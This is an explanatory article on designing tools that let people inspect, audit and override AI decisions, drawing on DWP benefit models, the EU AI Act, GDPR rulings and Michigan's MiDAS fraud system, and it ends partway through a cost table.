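# Tools for inspecting and overriding the decisions of AI systems

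## What an override tool is and who uses it

An override tool is software that lets a person see how an AI system arrived at a result, check that result against the record and replace it. Organisations need such tools wherever an AI system scores a benefit claim, marks a brain scan as urgent or runs a command on a server, because the people responsible for the outcome rarely built the system. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules or a radiologist who knows what a haemorrhage looks like can't be expected to read a model's code. They also need someone with the authority and time to use the tool, who knows whom to tell when the same error keeps recurring.

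An *override* happens when a person replaces a model output, or the decision drawn from it, with a different one. A *model output* is whatever the model produces, such as a score, a label, a recommendation, a text or a proposed action. A *decision* is what happens to a person or thing after rules and people have acted on that output. For example, a fraud score of 0.83 is a model output, and refusing the payment is a decision.

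### From output to decision

Several steps lead from the data about a case to its outcome. The model uses the data to compute a score. Software then compares the score with a *threshold*, the score above which the system treats a case differently. A rule sets what happens on either side of the threshold. For example, it might hold the payment on a claim that scores above the threshold and send the claim to a caseworker. A person may then act, and finally the money arrives or it does not.

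Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a chain of this kind. New claimants of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the department paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, describes a model that uses live claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, requests that score above a threshold go to an employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines them. The claimant can appeal.

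A person can intervene at any stage of an AI system's decision process. They can correct a wrong date of birth in the input, change the threshold, rewrite the rule, decide a single case themselves, or reverse the effect afterward. Each of these needs a different control, and often a different person to operate it.

### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical office receives 1,000 claims a day, 50 of which it should not pay. A model scores every claim and stops the 100 with the highest scores, and the office pays the other 900 without further checks. Stopped claims go into the *review queue*, the list of cases waiting for a *reviewer*, who judges the model's outputs and may override them. The reviewer is usually an expert in the work, not in machine learning.

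| | Should be paid | Should not be paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops the claim | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model lets the claim through | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The model catches 40 of the 50 bad claims, but it is wrong about 60 of the 100 claims it stops. It sorts 930 claims correctly, or 93%. Paying every claim without using the model would be right 95% of the time, so a single accuracy figure is of little use for deciding how much checking the model needs. A reviewer who checked all the stopped claims without error would make 60 *corrective overrides*, which replace a wrong output with a right one. The reviewer would still not see the 10 bad claims among the 900 the model let through.

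These proportions are realistic. The Guardian (2024), in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*, reported on a different DWP system, which picks out housing benefit claims for checks. Over three years, about two-thirds of the claims it flagged as high risk turned out to be legitimate. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, put the cost of the needless checks at about £4.4 million. In *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the group also pointed out that two-thirds of the flagged cases reviewed in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount, so an error rate measured before launch is a weak guide to how much work reviewers will face afterwards.

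### Inspecting, auditing and overriding

People tend to use "oversight" for inspecting, auditing and overriding, but a person needs different things to do each. Inspecting means looking at one case to see which data went in, what score came out and which rule applied. Auditing means examining a body of cases, usually afterwards, against a standard such as a legal duty, an error target or equal treatment of groups. Overriding means changing a result or the process that produces it.

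It is possible to do one of these without the others. The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens after Brexit, looked into concerns that the advances model disadvantaged certain nationalities. According to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), IMA staff visited the department, discussed classified material and closed the case, satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This audit changed no claim, and the IMA could publish hardly any of the detail.

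The DWP employee who handles a referral is in nearly the opposite position. They can refuse or release the money but cannot inspect the model's role, because DWP does not tell them the score or even that a model picked the case.

A comment box is not an override either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors read the logs afterwards and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of that feedback before letting it alter the assistant, so it fed into the model only once. The researchers redesigned the interface, and some of the changes helped, but the tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered. A study of eight people in one course cannot settle much,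 but it makes a persuasive case that no screen design can make up for a missing connection between a correction and its effect.

### Five powers and five roles

The powers to override differ mostly in how many cases they touch.

| Power | In the benefits office | Reach | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one result | Release a wrongly stopped claim | One claim | Reviewer |
| Hold a group of cases | Suspend refusals for every claim that came through a faulty data feed | Perhaps dozens | Supervisor |
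| Change a rule or threshold | Raise the score at which the system stops a payment | Every later claim that the change affects | Model owner |
| Roll back a model | Return to last month's version | Every later claim | Model owner |
| Stop the system | Switch off scoring and process claims without it | All 1,000 a day | Model owner or supervisor, under rules agreed beforehand |

*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier version or state. The harm from a mistaken override grows with the number of decisions it affects. A reviewer who wrongly releases a claim loses one payment, while a badly chosen threshold can stop hundreds of valid claims before anyone notices. Wider powers therefore call for more checks, though not always for more senior people to hold them. In an air traffic example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), front-line controllers may disable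 a malfunctioning system themselves, because aircraft in flight can't wait for a manager to decide.

The supervisor runs the queue and sees patterns that no single reviewer can. The model owner is responsible for the model's behaviour, versions and settings. The auditor takes no part in the daily work and reads the record. The affected person, here the claimant, holds none of the five powers but often knows a fact that would change the result, and can prompt a correction by supplying it or by appealing. Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles, and one person may fill several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrules it on one patient and reports the pattern to the hospital's safety officer has acted as both user and overseer.

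### Required steps and corrections

Writers on AI commonly distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

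The difference is easiest to see when reviewers don't act. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office fall a week behind. If each stopped claim needs a reviewer's verdict, the 60 good claimants in each day's queue wait without money. If the office instead refuses stopped claims automatically after two days unless a reviewer objects, the same backlog leads it to wrongly refuse 60 claims a day. The screens and staff could be the same in both cases. An older scale of automation levels places "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has limited time to veto" on adjacent levels, and Baum and Laux object that the scale treats a difference in kind as just another step.

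Whether a person makes every decision depends on where the process is taken to begin and end. DWP's record for its advances model says that a human makes all payment decisions, but it also compares referred requests with requests that are "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if "decision" means a decision on a referred request. An employee must act on those requests, while a request that no control picks out can be paid without anyone acting. A specification for an override tool should therefore state, for each possible outcome, whether a person must act, may act or has no part.

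Corrections also differ in timing. A person may set limits before the system runs, intervene before an output takes effect, or review past cases and adjust the system for the future. For Baum and Laux, the timing depends on whether a decision can still be changed, not on how much time has passed. If an office releases its decisions only after a batch review on Friday, the reviewer can still change each one. An appeal doesn't fit neatly into these categories because it corrects one past decision and may not change the system, so the tool needs a separate place for appeals.

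They also argue that only the correcting role counts as oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so out of habit, meets the causal test for being in the loop but isn't overseeing the process. The same person can hold both roles, but running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it. Where it isn't feasible to have a second person at the same desk, they suggest putting an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

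### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, propose three levels of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm occurs. Systemic oversight looks at cases in aggregate and leads to recalibration, retraining or changes in how people work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

Their hiring example shows how the layers depend on one another. A system transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the rating. The hiring manager sees a warning about audio quality, ignores the rating for that applicant and judges the interview directly. A technician monitors whether ratings shift for whole groups, and a compliance officer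 judges whether a reported problem is a matter of fairness. Either can stop the rating module. When the researchers filled in their own template for this case, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025, and its developers tried it on four worked examples they wrote themselves. These examples provide some evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces harm in a working office.

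DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) shows why the systemic layer needs its own data. It compares how often the model referred different groups with how often employees then refused the money. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer non-UK nationals as UK nationals, but employees refused the referred requests of both groups at about the same rate. It was 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but employees were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's referred requests. DWP kept the model in service and decided to retrain it. No employee could have found these disparities from single referrals, and neither could an auditor who only checked that nationality was absent from the inputs. However, the comparison counts a referral as correct when an employee refused payment, so any error the employees share with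 the model would count as a success.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can fail in two opposite directions. The first is *automation bias*, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and the EU's AI Act mentions it by name (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Researchers separate errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. In the benefits office, a reviewer who refuses one of the 60 good claims because the model stopped it makes an error of commission. A caseworker who overlooks the false address in one of the 10 bad claims on the desk because no warning came up makes an error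 of omission.

Measuring the bias requires knowing what the person would have done alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in computational pathology, describes a measure from an earlier review that counts the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong output. This requires a record of the person's judgement before the output appeared, which few review screens collect.

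*Algorithm aversion* means disregarding a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. A reviewer who has spent all morning releasing good claims that the system stopped may start to release bad ones too. Human factors researchers have an older term, *disuse*, for the under-use of automation, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. The office should expect some disuse, since 60 of every 100 stops are false alarms.

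A good reviewer and a careless one can have the same *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that a reviewer changes. If a system holds 100 claims and 60 of them are good, a faultless reviewer releases those 60, for a rate of 60%. A reviewer who releases 60 at random has the same rate but releases, on average, 36 good claims and 24 bad ones.

### The parts of the tool

The tool has five parts. The *decision log* stores the inputs, versions, output, human action and effect for each case, and nobody can audit or hear an appeal properly without it. The review screen shows the reviewer the information needed to judge a case. The override control changes the result and updates the payment to match. It also prompts the reviewer for a *reason code*, a fixed category that records why they accepted or overrode the output, so that a supervisor can count causes instead of reading thousands of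 notes. Adjustable rules let authorised staff change thresholds, hold groups of cases and roll back versions without waiting for a new software release. Tests check the people as well as the code, partly through *seeded test cases*, which have known right answers and are mixed in with real cases to see whether reviewers catch errors.

The same parts appear, in altered form, when the system is an *AI agent*, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as files, commands and web services. The reviewer may see an *approval prompt*, a request from the agent for permission to take one action, and may have to override a command that would delete a directory a second after approval.

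## What the law requires the tool to make possible

Several laws now require organisations to give people the means to inspect and override AI systems. Their key terms are "meaningful", "competence", "authority" and "override". The laws rarely specify features such as a log, a screen or a button, so a development team has to turn each term into something it can build and test.

The EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive require human involvement. Under the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), its British counterpart and California's privacy rules, involving a person can instead exempt a decision from the strictest provisions. That exemption gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, but less reason to make the reviewer effective.

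### The AI Act's dates, guidelines and standards

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score creditworthiness or act as a safety component in a medical device. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the fictional benefits office buys its scoring model, the seller is the provider and the office is the deployer.

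The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit and education. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Neither date depends on the standards being ready. A system in use before its date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule.

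The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission has yet to issue guidelines on the requirements themselves. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the classification text as a draft. It interprets the draft to mean that a system may still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reads it more strictly, concluding that human involvement has no effect on classification. On either reading, an employer can't rely on a manager's formal approval to avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

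The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is also a draft. Once the Commission has cited a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The German standards body DIN listed 7 October 2026 as the end of public comment on its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and still listed the text as a draft in November. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first standard that the Commission cited for the Act concerns quality management and gives no presumption of meeting the oversight requirement.

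The published standard may closely resemble the draft. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive comment stage. Comments would then inform the next version.

### Article 14, power by power

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight duty as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Providers can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

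Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The benefits office would need a plain statement of the model's record beside the review queue: 60 of every 100 stopped claims are good, 10 bad claims a day get through, and the provider never tested the model on, say, self-employed claimants. It would also need live counts, so that if the model normally stops 100 claims a day and one day stops 300, someone can notice the same day.

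Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is harder to specify because a developer can't build awareness. A banner telling reviewers not to trust the score too much would arguably satisfy the wording, even if it changed no one's behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and they question whether the law should require only awareness. A more useful function would show reviewers which wrong outputs they had accepted.

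The third requirement is that reviewers can interpret the output correctly, so they need to know what a score means. A fraud score of 0.83 might be an estimated probability, or it might only rank a claim against others. A reviewer who mistakes a rank for a probability could refuse far too many claims. The tool therefore has to define the score, show the main data used to calculate it, and show the threshold. The law takes into account the interpretation methods available, so the tool does not have to give an explanation that no method can produce.

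Under Article 14(4)(d), an overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. If the overseer decides not to use the system, there must be a way to handle the claim manually. To override the output, the overseer replaces the stop with a release. A reversal may come after the office has refused the money, so the tool has to restore the payment and correct any other system that received the refusal.

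These requirements assume that the reviewer knows there is an output. DWP employees who handle referrals do not know this, so they cannot choose to disregard the output. The Act does not bind a British department acting in Britain, but an EU office that used the same design would find it hard to show that it complied.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state". The office has to decide what that state is. If it pays every claim while scoring is stopped, it pays 50 a day that it shouldn't, but if it holds them all, 950 people a day wait for money they are owed. If the stop button only switches off the model, what happens to the claims depends on how the software handles a missing score.

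Article 14(4) does not expressly mention changing a threshold or returning to an earlier model version, though the power to intervene in the system's operation is broad enough to include both. A specification that only copied the article's list could easily omit them.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, has an additional rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The tool should hide the first person's verdict from the second to keep the two checks separate.

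### The people who oversee the system

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In software, competence and training are conditions for access to the queue, and authority is permission to release a payment without asking a supervisor. Support mostly means time and staffing, such as a caseload that leaves room to read the file and a specialist to call.

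According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often offer an organisation chart as proof that they meet these requirements. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person could have changed a particular result. Permission records, training dates and overrides that took effect are better evidence.

The 2026 amendments weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they have to support its development. The stricter duty for overseers remains in the consolidated text, which is available in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

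Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, and to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The deployer can't suspend use promptly if only the provider can switch the system off. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

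### GDPR Article 22 and two court rulings

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Running the same model again would not meet this requirement, so the tool needs an appeal route, a case file that accepts new facts and a reviewer who can change the result.

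The word "solely" left a gap. A scoring company could argue that it only produced a number, while a lender could argue that its employee made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this gap in December 2023 in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

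The ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance on the system becomes too strong. An override rate near zero would weaken the lender's case, but a high rate would not prove that reviews were careful. A more useful record would show what other information the reviewer considered and how it affected the result.

A second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned a mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that a person in this position is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

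This suggests a tool with which the benefits office could store the exact model version and inputs, change one input at a time, and report which changes would have put the claim below the threshold. Someone would then have to explain the result in plain language. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

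The GDPR may change. Arthur Cox reported in December 2026 that the Council had agreed its position on a proposal to simplify data protection rules.

### Protection for staff who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and can request a review. The platform must answer a review request in writing within two weeks.

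The directive also requires enough staff to oversee the systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no comparable protection, though reviewers who expect a reprimand for slow or unpopular overrides will probably override fewer decisions.

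The protection complicates the design of the decision log. Supervisors need the record of overrides to find errors and patterns, but managers could use it to punish people who override too often. Role-based access can help, as can keeping raw override counts out of performance reviews. Employers can still assess a reviewer's accuracy, since they need to be able to address incompetence.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

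Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR. It allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if nobody had "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

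The British test and the AI Act can lead to different conclusions about the same job. A DWP employee who looks at all the available information and decides whether to pay may well be meaningfully involved in that decision. But Article 14 would require the employee to be able to interpret the model's output and monitor the model, and the employee can do neither.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology give a more detailed definition. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare have to comply from 1 January 2027. Human involvement requires a reviewer who

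- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology does not count as automated decision-making technology under the rules. The second condition is the most useful for design because it excludes a reviewer who sees only a score. The tool has to give the reviewer access to the rest of the file, although a log showing that someone opened a document can't prove that they read it.

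### From duties to evidence

| Duty | Function needed | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor (AI Act, Article 14) | Statement of known errors; live counts and alerts | Reviewers can name the main failure cases; each alert has a recorded response |
| Stay alert to automation bias (Article 14) | Feedback on wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | Share of seeded errors caught, measured repeatedly |
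| Interpret the output (Article 14) | Definition of the score, threshold and main data | Reviewers correctly explain a sample of scores |
| Disregard, override or reverse (Article 14) | Manual route; changed result; reversal of effects | Cases traced from the override to the payment |
| Stop safely (Article 14) | Halt control and an agreed fallback | Dated drill, with the outcome for waiting cases |
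| Assign capable staff (Article 26) | Access tied to training; permission to change results | Training and permission records; time available per case |
| Allow intervention and contest (GDPR; UK Act) | Appeal route to a person who can accept new facts | Appeal outcomes, reasons and changed decisions |
| Explain the result (C-203/22) | Plain account of how other data would change it | Explanation reproduced from the stored model version |
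| Protect those who override (Platform Work Directive) | Restricted access to individual override records | Access logs and personnel decisions |
| Involve a person meaningfully (UK Act; California) | Full case file and authority to decide | Reasons that draw on information beyond the score |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. A training certificate shows that someone attended, while a traced payment shows that at least one override worked. Only a test with known answers can show whether reviewers notice the decisions that need changing. Banks and makers of health software also have their own record-keeping rules.

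### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that functions like these can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and found three broad approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

His first claim, an empirical one, is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge whether an algorithm's advice is good, they defer to bad advice, and they override good advice in ways that can introduce new errors and bias. Explanations and training don't reliably solve the problem. A rule against solely automated decisions is weaker still, because an agency can satisfy it by involving a person who adds little to the decision.

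The second claim follows from the first. A human check makes it easier to approve an algorithm that people would otherwise reject as too inaccurate or too intrusive. The agency can answer critics by pointing to the reviewer, and the vendor can describe its product as mere advice. When something goes wrong, the employee who clicked "approve" tends to get the blame. Oversight then gives people a false sense of security and protects the institutions that chose the system.

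The argument applies to the benefits office, where the model wrongly stops 60 people's payments a day. An official might defend that number by saying that reviewers correct the mistakes, without having measured how many they correct. If reviewers released only 20 of the 60 payments, the other 40 people would lose their money even though the process formally included a human, an appeal route and a working override button.

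Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a person's ability to override a system does not show in the system's output and decays when the system performs well. Regulators enforcing the law can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers such procedures a poor proxy for capability. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the distinction between procedure and capability holds regardless.

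### Conditions and tests as replies

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) accepts that oversight often fails and sets four conditions under which it could succeed. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer who has no permission to override the system, can't see the file, or is exhausted at the end of a shift doesn't meet these conditions.

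Gaube and colleagues add that oversight succeeds only if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement so that the two together outperform either alone. A specification should state which of these it requires, because a person who can process claims by hand during an outage may still be poor at spotting one wrong score among a hundred plausible ones.

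Listing conditions does not answer Green's criticism, because an organisation can list them all and still fail to meet them. Gaube and colleagues cite his point that people may sometimes be unable to provide oversight. They also warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm.

A duty to test is the stronger reply, because a failed test can be a reason not to deploy the system. Green himself proposes a version of this duty. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

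The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems. It also requires that people can "effectively" oversee these systems, which supports an argument for including reviewers in the tests. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require a trial of the deployer's own staff.

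Bauer looks to contracts instead. A provider could promise to pay more than the client's actual loss if its human fallback failed, which would be too expensive for a provider without a real fallback. In his model, this works only if courts will enforce such large payments, and he knows of no court that has yet recognised maintaining human capability as an interest that justifies them. In the benefits example, the payment would also go to the office, as the client, rather than to the claimant whose money the office wrongly stopped.

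## Choosing which cases a person reviews, and when

Even a reviewer who catches most errors does little good if the wrong cases reach the queue or the right ones arrive too late. An office has to choose which outputs a person reviews and when, find enough reviewers, and decide what happens to a case before anyone has reviewed it.

### Before, during or after

A person can review an output before it takes effect, intervene while the system runs, or reverse the result afterwards.

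Human review before a decision takes effect suits decisions that are hard to undo, provided the case can wait. A family that loses its rent money may lose its home, and a later payment won't bring the home back. But this review delays every case it covers, including those the model got right, and the number of staff has to grow with the number of cases.

Intervention suits processes where waiting for permission would be dangerous, such as driving or automated insulin delivery. It works only if the person is paying attention and has enough time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so it is better to alert them with an alarm than to rely on them to watch a screen. Whether someone can intervene also depends on how often they have to and how much effort each intervention takes,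 so a controller who copes well with one problem an hour may fail at one a minute.

Reversing decisions afterwards works well when there are many small decisions that are easy to undo. A spam filter that hides a wanted message does little harm if the recipient can find the message in a folder and move it back. Nobody has to wait for a review, and staff spend time only on contested cases. However, someone has to notice the error, and the office must be able to restore what the person lost.

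An office can combine all three. The benefits office might review stopped claims before it refuses them, watch the daily number of stops for a sudden jump, and check a sample of paid claims.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency relied heavily on reversing decisions afterwards, though they were slow and painful to undo. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. MiDAS followed fixed rules called logic trees, and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A trained model used in the same way would have raised the same problem of relying on later reversal.

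According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), MiDAS sent a worker a questionnaire when it detected a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits the worker had claimed. Workers had 10 days to answer if they had opted for electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. The program had no way to establish intent, but a worker who didn't answer in time was found to have knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the worker indicated that the false information was unintentional.

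MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. A worker who didn't appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment, and if they didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The chance of a correction therefore depended on people reading their notices. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, last drew benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and received no reply. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

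Only about one in 14 fraud cases from the period went through appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports 4,955 that did and 62,784 that did not.

When the agency re-examined the cases without appeals, it reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher rate, 93%, for an earlier stage of the review that covered 22,427 cases. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, and the software had no way to judge intent.

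An investigator had been involved in the other 22,589 cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of those. The investigators may not explain the gap between 85% and 44%, because they may have received different kinds of case. They also had a poor basis for catching errors, because staff made their findings with the same logic trees as the software.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, traced 72% of the reversals in this second group to the agency's practice of averaging a worker's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 in every week of unemployment. A reviewer who averages wages the same way will also find fraud in that case.

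CSG, a consulting company, had advised the state to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software. That would have been safer than no review, but it would have made agreeing easier than disagreeing.

The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. Repayment took years. In 2019, the state put the refunds at more than $20.8 million for nearly 40,000 people, with about 500 people yet to claim theirs (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). In 2024, it announced final court approval of a separate $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2024), which covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan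 Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

Cahoo's own lawsuit was less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of two agency supervisors. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no clearly established law required more. A process can pass that legal test and still have a very high error rate.

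### Sending doubtful cases to people

An office that can't review every case can use the model's uncertainty to choose which ones a person reviews. In *selective prediction*, the model handles a case only when its confidence is high enough, and a person handles the rest. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model handles, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Requiring more confidence lowers coverage and should lower selective risk.

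If the benefits office sends all 100 stopped claims to reviewers and lets the model decide the other 900, coverage is 90% and selective risk falls from 7% to 1.1% (10 errors in 900).

Routing claims by confidence works only if the scores match how often the model is right. If a model is well *calibrated*, about 20% of the claims to which it gives a 20% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. A model can also be confident and wrong, especially about cases unlike those in its training data, and reviewers would not see those errors. The office can catch some of them by also sending reviewers claims with missing or unusual data, and a few chosen at random.

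Uncertainty about a claim is also different from the chance that the output is wrong. Suppose the model stops two claims, one with a 50% chance of fraud and one with a 20% chance. The first claim is more uncertain, but stopping the second is more likely to be a mistake, because there is an 80% chance that it is legitimate. If both mistakes would be equally harmful, a reviewer should look at the second claim first.

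*Learning to defer* also takes the reviewer's abilities into account. Developers train the routing on past results from both the model and the reviewers, so that a case goes to a person when the person is likely to do better. For example, the model might be wrong on 30% of claims from self-employed people and reviewers on 35%, because both find the accounts confusing. On claims from people who have recently moved house, the model might be wrong 15% of the time and reviewers only 3%. Routing by the model's confidence would send reviewers the self-employed claims first, but they would reduce errors only on the house moves.

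The method needs reliably correct answers and a record of how reviewers perform on many kinds of cases. That record can go out of date when experienced staff leave or the queue gets longer.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these considerations. Review a case when

p × L × d > r

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *r* is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that a review can be expected to prevent.

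Suppose a wrong output in the benefits office costs £200, reviewers catch 75% of errors, and a review costs £10. For the third row of the table, suppose also that the office can use the model's scores to pick out 50 passed claims that include five of the 10 bad ones.

| Group of claims | p | Expected loss prevented per review | Worth £10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.6 | £90 | Yes |
| Passed, on average | 10/900 | About £1.70 | No |
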